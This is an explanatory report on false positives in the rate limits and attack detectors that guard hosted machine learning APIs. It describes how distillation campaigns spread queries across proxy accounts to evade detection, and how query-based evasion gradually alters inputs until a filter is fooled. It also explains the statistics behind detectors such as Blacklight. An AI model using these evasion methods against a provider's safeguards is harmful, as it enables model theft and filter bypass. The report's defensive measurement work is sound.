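# False positives in rate limits and attack detectors for machine learning APIs

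## What do query limits and attack detectors do, and how can they hurt a legitimate user?

Many companies that build machine learning models keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A customer's program sends the model a query, such as an image to classify or a prompt to answer, through an application programming interface (API) and receives the answer the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft typically charge per query, and that the customer sees only inputs and outputs, not the model's design or its internal numbers.

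API providers control access to their models in two ways. A rate limit caps how many queries, or how much text, one account, key or network address may send in a given time. An attack detector searches queries for signs that somebody is trying to copy the model or find inputs that fool it. Both measures also affect people who are doing nothing wrong. A false positive occurs when a detector flags a legitimate query or account as an attack.

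### The path of a query

Suppose a shop uses a hosted language model to sort customers' emails. The shop's program sends each email's text with a key that identifies the shop's account. The provider's servers first compare the account's recent use with its rate limit. If the account is under the limit, they pass the query to the model. If it is over, they hold the query back or return an error, and the model doesn't run. This check depends only on how much the account has used the service, so a query that fails may succeed unchanged a minute later.

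After the model answers a query, the provider logs the query, the account, the time and the network address. Detectors work on this log. Some run as queries come in, while others run hours or days later, so a customer may get thousands of normal answers before the provider acts. A detector may score a single query, everything one account has sent, or a traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or more accounts. A stateful detector stores past queries and compares new ones with them.

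Khilar (2026) built a detector of the broadest kind in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Once a week, it turns every query into a list of numbers that represents its topic, then looks for a group of accounts whose queries are more alike than those of any ordinary group in earlier weeks. An account can be in such a group even if none of its own queries is odd.

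### Two attacks that need many queries

Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers it gives through its API. The attacker collects or writes a large set of queries, records the model's answer to each, and trains a second model to give the same answers. For language models, this is usually called distillation. AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells a service for it. But providers forbid distilling their models without permission, because a competitor could then copy a model for the price of the queries, which is far less than the provider spent developing it.

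In query-based evasion, the attacker instead wants one input that the model gets wrong, such as a banned picture that an image filter lets through. The attacker starts with a picture the filter blocks, changes it very slightly, sends it, and checks whether the model's confidence has dropped. The attacker keeps the changes that help, discards the rest, and repeats the process until the filter passes a picture that looks the same to a human. If the API returns only a label, the attacker has to find the border between "blocked" and "allowed" from yes-or-no answers, which takes longer.

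Both attacks need many queries because each answer reveals little. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take that many queries for a single step of the search. Practical attacks change many numbers at once and need far fewer queries, but still often hundreds or thousands. For extraction, Khilar measured how much a model gains from more queries. A small language model that could solve 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems gained 7.5 percentage points after training on 1,000 questions and answers, 10.4 points after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. The answers came from an existing dataset, not from a live model under attack. More queries did not always help, as another small model, which already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing more from 900.

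To stop these attacks, a provider first monitors the number of queries, then looks for patterns in them. Evasion produces many near-identical inputs, while extraction produces many queries that exercise the skill the attacker wants to copy. Legitimate users can produce the same patterns. A photographer may upload twenty versions of one picture, and a tutoring company may send only mathematics questions.

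### The disclosures of 2026

For years extraction was mainly a subject for academic papers, but in February 2026 two large providers published accounts of campaigns against their own models. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's language model. The prompts were designed to make Gemini write out its full internal reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The group inferred from the breadth of the questions that the campaign was an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. According to the group, Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

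Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) came out eleven days later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with requests from unrelated customers.

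Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a developer testing a new product can reach in a day. The prompts were also inconspicuous. Anthropic's example told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning, which Anthropic conceded may look benign on its own. The campaign was detectable because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

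Later campaigns show that request volume per account is a poor way to separate attackers from customers. Khilar cites two from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the larger, about 3,500 accounts, all using one fixed prompt, sent 151 million exchanges in three months, or several hundred per account per day. In the other, a reseller forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. No rate limit could stop the second campaign without making the service useless to nearly everyone else, so a provider has to look for links between accounts, which requires judgement that counting requests does not.

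In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the three companies that Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

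The agencies ask American providers to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and behaviour, to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, and to share what they find with one another. The signs to monitor include heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput as high as a large enterprise's. Legitimate customers can show all of these signs too. For example, a company that moves a finished product from one provider to another will run its new account at full load on the first day.

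The advice on altering responses has drawn the most comment. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the changes the agencies propose: shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style. The agencies advise providers not to tell the account holder, because a distiller who learned of the change would switch to another route, but to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. This assumes that a provider can distinguish an evaluator or a large business customer from a distiller, and SecureWorld doubts that behavioural rules can do this reliably.

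It is less clear how sure a provider should be before it acts. The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the measure is for "high-confidence" cases. Most wrongly flagged customers would presumably fall between these levels of certainty.

In their February disclosures, Google and Anthropic published their own counts of what they caught, but neither reported how many legitimate customers its systems had flagged. Anthropic wrote that it wants countermeasures that make Claude's answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but it gave no error rate that would let anyone check.

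### Being limited and being suspected

A user can run into these controls in two ways. The first is by hitting a limit. The shop in the example above gets a rush of emails before Christmas, so its program sends more queries than the account allows, and some of them fail. Nobody suspects the shop of anything, because the limit applies to every account of its type. The error message normally gives the reason, and the shop can wait, spread out its queries or pay for a higher limit.

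The second way a legitimate user can be hurt is when the provider or its software wrongly flags them as an attacker. Waiting does not undo this. The customer may not learn which queries caused the problem, or even that there is one. Strictly speaking, only this second case is a false positive, since a rate limit that stops the shop's 1,001st query has worked as designed.

Rate limits and attack detectors are easy to confuse because a provider may slow down accounts that a detector has flagged, which looks to the customer like any other limit. The same behaviour can also trigger both. For example, a new customer who uses the full allowance on the first day will reach the rate limit and match one of the warning signs in the US advisory.

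In rough order of severity, the possible consequences are these:

1. Delay: the provider holds queries in a queue or makes the customer's program wait before it tries again.
2. Refusal: the program gets an error in place of an answer. If the customer has built a product on the API, the customer's own users see the failure.
3. Degraded answers: the model still replies, and the customer still pays, but the reasoning is thinner or the provider has altered the text in some other way.
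4. Warning: the provider tells the customer that the account appears to break the terms of use, and asks for a change or an explanation.
5. Suspension: the provider closes the account for a time, often until somebody has reviewed it. Everything that depends on the API stops.
6. Ban: the provider closes the account for good and may turn away new accounts from the same person or company.

Rate limits cause most of the delays and refusals. The other four responses normally follow from suspicion. The ranking is by how much access the customer loses, but degraded answers would rank higher if it were by how easily the customer can respond. A customer can reply to a warning, but one whose answers have quietly become worse has nothing to reply to, and may blame the model or pass the poor answers on. SecureWorld points out that, since the advisory made the practice public, legitimate heavy users have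 reason to wonder whether it already affects them.

### How to count the errors

Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag the item if its score is above a threshold the provider has chosen. The invented figures below show how one detector might classify 1,100 accounts at two thresholds.

| | Accounts | Flagged at threshold 0.9 | Flagged at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
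| Attacking | 100 | 60 | 90 |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the detector flags. At the higher threshold it is 10 out of 1,000, or 1% of accounts. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the detection rate to 90%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 5%, so the detector flags 40 more innocent customers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a score that better separates attacks from legitimate use.

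Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are attackers, depends on both rates and on how common attackers are. On a real service, attackers are likely to be much rarer than one account in eleven.

A provider does not know in advance which accounts are legitimate, so it sets the threshold using past traffic that it believes is clean, aiming for a chosen false-positive rate. This step is called calibration. The rate means little without its unit, such as weeks or queries. Khilar aimed for a detector that raises an alarm in at most 1% of the weeks without an attack, or about one false alarm every two years. If a detector instead flags 1% of legitimate queries, a service that handles a million of them a day will have 10,000 false alarms daily.

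## How is the false-positive rate measured, and why can a low one still mean mostly innocent suspects?

To measure a false-positive rate, a researcher decides what the detector will judge (a query, an account, or a week), collects traffic believed to be legitimate, sets the threshold on one part of it, and counts how many items the detector flags in the rest. Each step involves a choice, and some choices can change the result more than tenfold.

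Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, followed these steps with a detector that judges traffic in windows of 1,500 queries. Like Khilar's detector, it turns each query into a list of numbers, but it measures how far the window as a whole lies from past legitimate queries. The legitimate queries came from public collections of film reviews, news items, quiz questions and chat logs. Liu and colleagues put 80% of them in a reference pool and held back 20% for testing. They drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference pool, computed the distance within each pair, and set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then drew 50 windows from the held-back queries and counted how many the detector flagged. The detector flagged 0.3% of legitimate windows, averaged over fourteen combinations of attack and legitimate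 traffic with three runs of each.

The false-positive rate was lower than the expected rate of about 5% for such a threshold, probably because the detector compares each test window with 20 reference batches and averages the distances, which smooths out chance variation. Each calibration distance came from a single comparison. With one reference batch per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%. A provider that copied the threshold rule but left out the averaging would get more than fifteen times as many false alarms.

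### What counts as one item

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate queries at random, an account that sends 100 legitimate queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag. For such accounts, the false-positive rate is 1% per query but 63% per account. In practice, false flags tend to cluster on certain accounts, so the per-account rate would be lower, but nobody can calculate it from the per-query rate alone.

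The right unit for a false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a language model's internal activity for signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack. It looks for misuse rather than copying, but the same questions apply to its error rate. The detector produces a new score at every word fragment, but its threshold is set by the share of whole sessions flagged, because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session. A traffic window, by contrast, can be too large a unit, because it may hold queries from hundreds of accounts. A customer therefore can't work out from a rate of 0.3% of windows how likely the provider is to suspect them.

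### Whose traffic stands for "legitimate"

The measured false-positive rate depends most on which legitimate traffic is used to test the detector. Alfano and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in one dataset, then ran it on others. It flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a test set of the same kind, 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, and 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about computer security. One harmless security request was therefore about ten times as likely to trigger the detector as a whole coding session. A provider whose customers are mostly programmers could truthfully publish a rate near 0.6%, and its few security researchers could not tell from that figure that their own rate was much higher.

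A detector's false-positive rate can also rise sharply when it is used on a new kind of query. PRADA, an early detector of model copying, flagged between 0 and 0.6% of legitimate streams of image queries in its designers' tests. When Liu and colleagues ran it on text queries, it flagged 51.6%. SEAT, another detector designed for images, went from flagging under 0.05% of legitimate accounts to flagging 14.3%. Khilar tested Liu and colleagues' own detector outside their benchmark, calibrating it to flag 1% of real weeks of chat traffic, and it flagged 11.6%.

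*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found unrepresentative data, at least to some degree, in 90% of them. It also tested the effect of such data on detectors of malicious Android apps. One detector caught 96% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. The address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

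Tests of extraction detectors run the same risk. In some of Liu and colleagues' combinations, film reviews represent legitimate traffic and the attack queries derive from Wikipedia. A detector can do well on that test by recognising encyclopedia text, but it would then wrongly flag a customer who summarises encyclopedia articles.

Leaving out difficult cases also lowers the measured rate. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each passage in their main test set as harmful or harmless, and they didn't score passages on which the model's answers conflicted. Many of the false positives would presumably be among these borderline passages. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from test data, since the detector will have to classify such items in use.

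### How the threshold can go wrong

Calibration assumes that future legitimate traffic will resemble past traffic. Khilar set thresholds once, on the early weeks of a chat log, aiming for alarms in 1% of clean weeks. The alarms went off in 12% of the later clean weeks.

It also assumes that the past traffic contains no attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing attack queries into their reference pool. When attacks made up 1% of the pool, the false-positive rate stayed at 1.1% of windows, but it rose to 62.7% at 5% and 93.9% at 10%. Clean windows no longer matched the mixed reference, so an undetected attacker can cause a provider to flag nearly everybody else.

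Researchers can also accidentally make a detector look better than it is by choosing the threshold after looking at the test traffic. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on separate data and then keeping it fixed. A provider has to choose its threshold before traffic arrives, so it can't reproduce a false-positive rate that depends on seeing the traffic first.

### Why most suspects can be innocent

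Even if a provider avoids all these problems and knows that its detector flags exactly 1% of legitimate accounts, most of the accounts it flags may still be innocent, because legitimate accounts far outnumber attackers.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the standard account of this problem in computer security, begins with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test would detect 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it would also give a positive result to about 10,000 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base rate is the share of people who have the disease, and the fallacy is ignoring it when interpreting a positive result.

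For detectors, the quantity of interest is precision. If s is the share of all accounts that are attackers, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

The fraction's numerator is the share of all accounts that are attackers and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all accounts that are legitimate and flagged.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90% of those 50. Khilar uses the same proportion of attackers to illustrate a production service, though nobody outside the large providers knows the real one.

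| False-positive rate (accounts) | Innocent accounts flagged | Attackers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,998 | 45 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 45 | 82% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, about 22 of every 23 flagged accounts are innocent. Catching all 50 attackers would raise the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For that share to reach half, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one legitimate account in 2,200. If there were 500 attackers instead of 50, the share would be 31% even at a 1% false-positive rate, so a provider needs some estimate of how common attacks are to judge how many of its flags are correct.

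A flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate is still informative. It multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by 90 (the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate). But those odds start at 1 to 1,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 22. At those odds, a flag is a poor reason to close an account, though it does justify a closer look.

Axelsson worked through a similar case for a small computer network that logs a million records a day. If two intrusions a day each left ten records, 20 of the million would be hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. A provider's software that suspends accounts automatically poses a different danger, because it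 keeps acting on false alarms no matter how many there are. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because attackers make up a far larger share of accounts in them than on a real service. In the invented test in the previous section, one account in eleven was an attacker, and precision at the higher threshold was 86%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would be about 3% on the service with 50 attackers in 100,000 accounts. Khilar reports that 94 to 100% of the accounts in flagged groups were attackers, but attackers made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in those tests.

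### A year of weekly tests

The calculation above covers a single round of testing, but providers test continually. If a detector flags 1% of legitimate accounts each week, and each week is independent of the others, an innocent account has a 0.99^52, or 59%, chance of going a year without a flag and about a 41% chance of being flagged at least once. On the service with 100,000 accounts, more than 40,000 innocent customers would be flagged in a year. A provider that banned accounts at the first flag would remove about 800 innocent customers for each of its 50 attackers. To keep the yearly chance of a false flag at 1%, the weekly false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%.

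An account's false flags are unlikely to be independent from week to week, because customers tend to keep sending similar queries. At one extreme, the detector flags the same 1,000 innocent accounts every week, so only 1% of innocent customers are ever flagged, but each is flagged 52 times a year. At the other, it never flags the same account twice, and 52% of innocent customers are flagged once by the end of the year. The total is about 52,000 false flags either way, so dependence changes only how many customers receive them.

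Real services probably lie in between. Suppose 2% of legitimate accounts do unusual work and have a 25% chance of being flagged each week, while the rest have a chance of about 0.5%. The average is still 1% a week. Over a year, nearly all the unusual accounts and about 23% of the ordinary ones would be flagged at least once, or 25% of all legitimate accounts. The average rate would not show that some customers are routinely flagged by mistake, or that the provider could avoid a large share of its false alarms by investigating those accounts once and recording the result.

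The chance of a false alarm for the whole service compounds in the same way. Khilar ran a weekly detector on traffic without attacks, and it raised at least one alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs. A true weekly false-positive rate of 1% would produce an alarm in 15% of runs. The detector's actual rate was nearer 1.9%, which gives 26%, so a small calibration error almost doubled the chance of a false alarm over four months. Khilar also tried a method that adds up evidence over time and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it needs about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

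### How little a clean test proves

Some tests produce no false positives, but the true rate may still be above zero. A detector with a 10% chance of a false alarm each week would have an 8% chance of raising none in 24 independent weeks.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

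upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Khilar's detector raised no false alarm in 960 windows drawn from 24 weeks. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is 0.31% if each window counts as a separate trial, and 11.7% if each week does. Khilar chose the higher limit because windows from the same week share many of the same accounts, news and homework deadlines. If the detector raises no false alarm in one window from a quiet week, it will probably raise none in the other 39.

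The more alike the windows are, the fewer independent observations they are worth. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this for language model tests that ask several questions about one text. A group of results that always agree counts as one observation, while unrelated results each count separately. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. The 960 windows are probably worth more than 24 independent observations but far fewer than 960. A test with no false alarms can't show where in that range the number falls, because the results don't vary enough to estimate how strongly windows in the same week agree.

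A test with no false positives also has to be large to show that most suspects are guilty. One of the detectors that Alfano and colleagues compared flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and they give an upper limit of 0.12% for its false-positive rate. If those sessions had been accounts on the service with 50 attackers, a rate of 0.12% would mean about 120 innocent accounts flagged for every 45 attackers. So more than 3,000 results without a false positive would not rule out that most suspects are innocent. Ruling it out would take about 6,650 independent legitimate accounts with no flags. Showing that a weekly alarm for the whole service is false in at most 1% of weeks would take 299 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years.

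### Scores that hide the errors

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance in one number. Accuracy is the least useful number for this, because a detector that never flags anything would be 99.95% accurate on a service with 50 attackers in 100,000 accounts.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of legitimate items that the detector does not flag, so it gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a point of missed attacks. In the example above, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% raises balanced accuracy only from 94.5% to 95.0%, but it raises the share of suspects who are attackers from 4% to 82%. Liu and colleagues report 87.4% balanced accuracy, along with the detection and false-positive rates, for a detector that flagged one in seven legitimate windows.

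The ROC curve shows how the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together as the threshold falls. The area under it, often called AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate item. But the area counts every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% equally, while a provider can use only very low ones. A detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of them above it, would have an area of 0.99. Similarly, one detector in Khilar's tests had an area of 0.97 for the stealthiest campaign but caught it in at most 4% of weeks at its working threshold.

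Arp and colleagues recommend measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate that users of the detector could tolerate. This can change which detector looks best. On security questions, Alfano and colleagues' detector had the largest full area, but all three language models in the comparison scored higher when the area covered only false-positive rates below 10%. Even that limit is high, since a 10% rate would flag almost 10,000 innocent accounts in the example. A detection rate at a stated, very low false-positive rate would be more useful to a provider than either area.

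### Why nobody has the true labels

Researchers know which queries in a laboratory test are attacks because they put them there, but a provider sees only accounts and has to guess. A distiller and a company testing the model before buying it can send identical queries, so a reviewer who reads them may be no better than the detector at telling the two apart. Billing records, a conversation with the customer or evidence from other accounts might resolve the uncertainty, but often they won't. Appeals reveal some errors, though many people never appeal.

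Arp and colleagues suggest checking flagged items, or a random sample of all items, by hand. Reviewing a sample of flagged accounts can give an estimate of precision if the reviewers are usually right. Finding what the detector missed is much harder. In the example, five attackers remain among some 99,000 unflagged accounts, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them.

A provider can still find an upper limit for its false-positive rate without labelling any accounts. When attackers are rare, nearly all accounts are legitimate, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of all accounts that the detector flags. In the example, the detector flags 1,045 of 100,000 accounts, so the rate is at most about 1.05%. Any provider could publish the share of accounts it flags.

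If a provider closes flagged accounts and calibrates its detector on those that remain, its record of "legitimate" traffic gradually loses the honest customers who resemble attackers. Later tests would then understate how often the detector flags such customers.

### What a published rate should state

*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, shows that fuller reporting is practical. It counts a text as flagged only if the service recommends some action, gives a confidence interval for each rate, and calculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of texts are harmful. For precision it uses the pessimistic end of both intervals, because a test without false positives would otherwise imply a precision of 100%. A published false-positive rate for an API detector should state:

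1. What the detector judges (queries, sessions, windows, accounts or weeks), over what period, and what counts as a flag.
2. Where the legitimate traffic came from, when, and what the researchers left out, with separate rates for heavy and specialised users.
3. Which data set the threshold, what rate it aimed for, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the test results.
4. The number of flags and the number of items, with a confidence interval and the number of independent accounts or weeks behind it.
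5. The detection rate at the same threshold, and for which attacks.
6. The precision to expect at several plausible shares of attackers, including very small ones.
7. The share of legitimate accounts flagged at least once in a year, and how many of them the detector flags repeatedly.
8. Who decided which items were legitimate, on what evidence, and how many cases they could not settle.

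## Why do detectors of near-identical inputs flag ordinary users?

Published false-positive rates for detectors of query-based evasion tend to be very low, often 0.1% of queries or less, but most come from tests on unrelated pictures. Real customers often send pictures that closely resemble one another, and the same detectors can flag nearly all of that traffic.

Because evasion attacks rely on near-identical images, these detectors flag any image that is too close to one they have stored. This works only if ordinary images are far apart. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) checked this on ImageNet, a research collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On average, consecutive images in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs. But this comparison doesn't measure how different two photographs from the same customer are.

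### Distance to the nearest stored images

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It keeps a separate store of past images for each account. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, and is trained so that rotating, shifting or brightening the image barely changes them. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 closest images in the account's store and flags the new image if their average distance from it is below a threshold.

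Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square. The 0.1% is therefore a target they chose, not a false positive rate measured on new images. They noted that some earlier detectors of manipulated images aimed for a rate of about 5%, but conceded that a real service might need one below 0.1%.

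Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would probably lock out many ordinary users, because these detectors cancel any account they flag. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, half of all legitimate accounts would lose access by about their 700th image. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so a busy customer could reach that number in under half a minute. A new account would be flagged less often at first, because it has few stored images for the next one to resemble, but the rate would rise as more images were stored.

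Averaging over 50 images protects users who send short bursts of similar images. A photographer who uploads 20 versions of one picture probably won't be flagged, because the average also includes about 30 unrelated pictures. A security camera that sends one frame a second would fill all 50 places with near-identical frames in under a minute.

### Matching fragments of an image

Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, counts matching fragments instead of measuring distances. It works in four steps:

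1. It rounds each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the image out as one long row of numbers and slides a window of 20 or 50 numbers along the row, one number at a time.
3. For each window it computes a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input. A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps the 50 with the highest values.
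4. It compares these 50 hashes with those of every stored image, and flags the new image if more than 25 match those of any one of them.

With a threshold of 25 matches, Blacklight flagged under 0.1% of the images in four test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images each: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered the threshold to 15, the rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%.

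Blacklight refuses a flagged query but leaves the account open. Li, Shan and colleagues decided against banning accounts because a ban makes each false positive more harmful and a well-funded attacker would open more accounts.

Blacklight also uses one store for all customers and empties it every day or two. An attacker therefore gains little by splitting an attack across accounts, but one customer's image can match another customer's. If two shops upload the same product photograph from a supplier, Blacklight refuses the second shop's upload.

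PIHA, which Choi, Shin and Choi published in 2023, compares images by their overall appearance. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how neighbouring blocks compare. Because it discards brightness, two pictures of the same scene in different light can still match.

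*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Blacklight and PIHA on mixtures of attacks and ordinary images. On the three image collections with results for both detectors, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 0.08% of ordinary queries, about half of PIHA's rate. The paper's overall averages, 0.77% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA, are a misleading comparison because Blacklight's includes one run, out of 24, with a rate of 13%. That run used handwritten digits, for which there are no PIHA results.

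In the run with the 13% rate, only 4% of the queries that Blacklight flagged belonged to the attack. In the five other runs on digits, which used other attacks, Blacklight flagged at most 0.08% of ordinary images. The false positives in the 13% run therefore probably came from ordinary digits that matched the attacker's stored images rather than other ordinary digits. If so, one customer's attack can cause a detector with a shared store to refuse other customers.

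Li, Zhang and colleagues' detector is designed to avoid acting on a single chance match. It links each new image to the most similar earlier one and judges the whole cluster of linked images, so detection takes about 20 attack queries instead of five. Its average false-positive rate was 0.04%. But its designers trained it to recognize harmless clusters using randomly chosen images from the test collections, and a camera's frames would form a much larger and tighter cluster.

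### Ordinary traffic that repeats itself

Several common kinds of legitimate traffic consist mostly of near-identical images:

- Surveillance frames: a fixed camera sends the same background thousands of times a day.
- Burst photographs: a phone takes ten pictures in a second, and an app uploads them all for sorting or tagging.
- Retries: a program that gets no answer in time sends the same image again.
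- Regression tests: developers send a fixed set of inputs after every change to their software, to check that nothing has broken.

An exact retry doesn't trigger Chen and colleagues' detector unless it happens dozens of times, but Blacklight rejects it because all 50 hashes match those of the earlier query. Blacklight will keep rejecting it until the provider clears the stored hashes, up to two days later. A provider could avoid this problem by returning the earlier answer, since an attacker learns nothing new from an exact repeat.

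The two detectors also respond differently to regression tests. If a developer sent the same 1,000 pictures twice in a day, Blacklight would refuse every picture in the second run. Chen and colleagues' detector would tolerate the second run, but a team that tests automatically after every change might do 50 runs while the store still holds the pictures from earlier runs. Each picture would then have 50 exact copies in the store, at a distance of zero, and the team would lose its account.

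Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how Blacklight handles repetitive traffic. For each of three kinds of harmless traffic, they built 100 sequences of 50 images, once with Blacklight's CIFAR-10 settings and once with its ImageNet settings.

| Harmless sequences | Flagged, CIFAR-10 settings | Flagged, ImageNet settings |
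|---|---|---|
| Random images from the collection | 0 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| One image with random noise added each time | 97 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

A customer submitting camera footage would therefore almost certainly trigger the detector within 50 frames. Even the random ImageNet photographs were flagged more often than Blacklight's published rate suggests. If one flagged image was enough to flag a sequence, 18 flagged sequences in 100 mean that about 0.4% of images were flagged, about four times the published ceiling of 0.1%.

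The same problem can occur with data other than pictures. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) adapted Chen and colleagues' method to a service that classifies apps as harmless or malicious. It described each app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app uses a particular library, and left out the neural network that compares pictures. On both of the paper's collections of Android apps, the adapted method missed many attacks and had a high false-positive rate, perhaps partly because apps built from the same libraries share many features.

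### More stored images, more chance matches

Even customers who never repeat themselves face a growing risk as the store fills, because every stored image is another chance for a coincidental match. Suppose a legitimate image has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given stored image. If matches are independent, the chance that it matches at least one of n stored images is

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

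The false positive rate is then 1% with 10,000 stored images, about 10% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. Li, Shan and colleagues expected a service to receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. A detector that performs very well on a small test collection could therefore refuse most customers within a day.

Blacklight's published false-positive rate doesn't rule out a much higher rate with a larger store of past queries. If 10,000 test images pass through a store that starts empty, each is compared with 5,000 earlier images on average. A false-positive rate of 0.1% in such a test would mean a one in five million chance of a false match with each stored image. With a million images in the store, the same detector would flag 18% of legitimate images.

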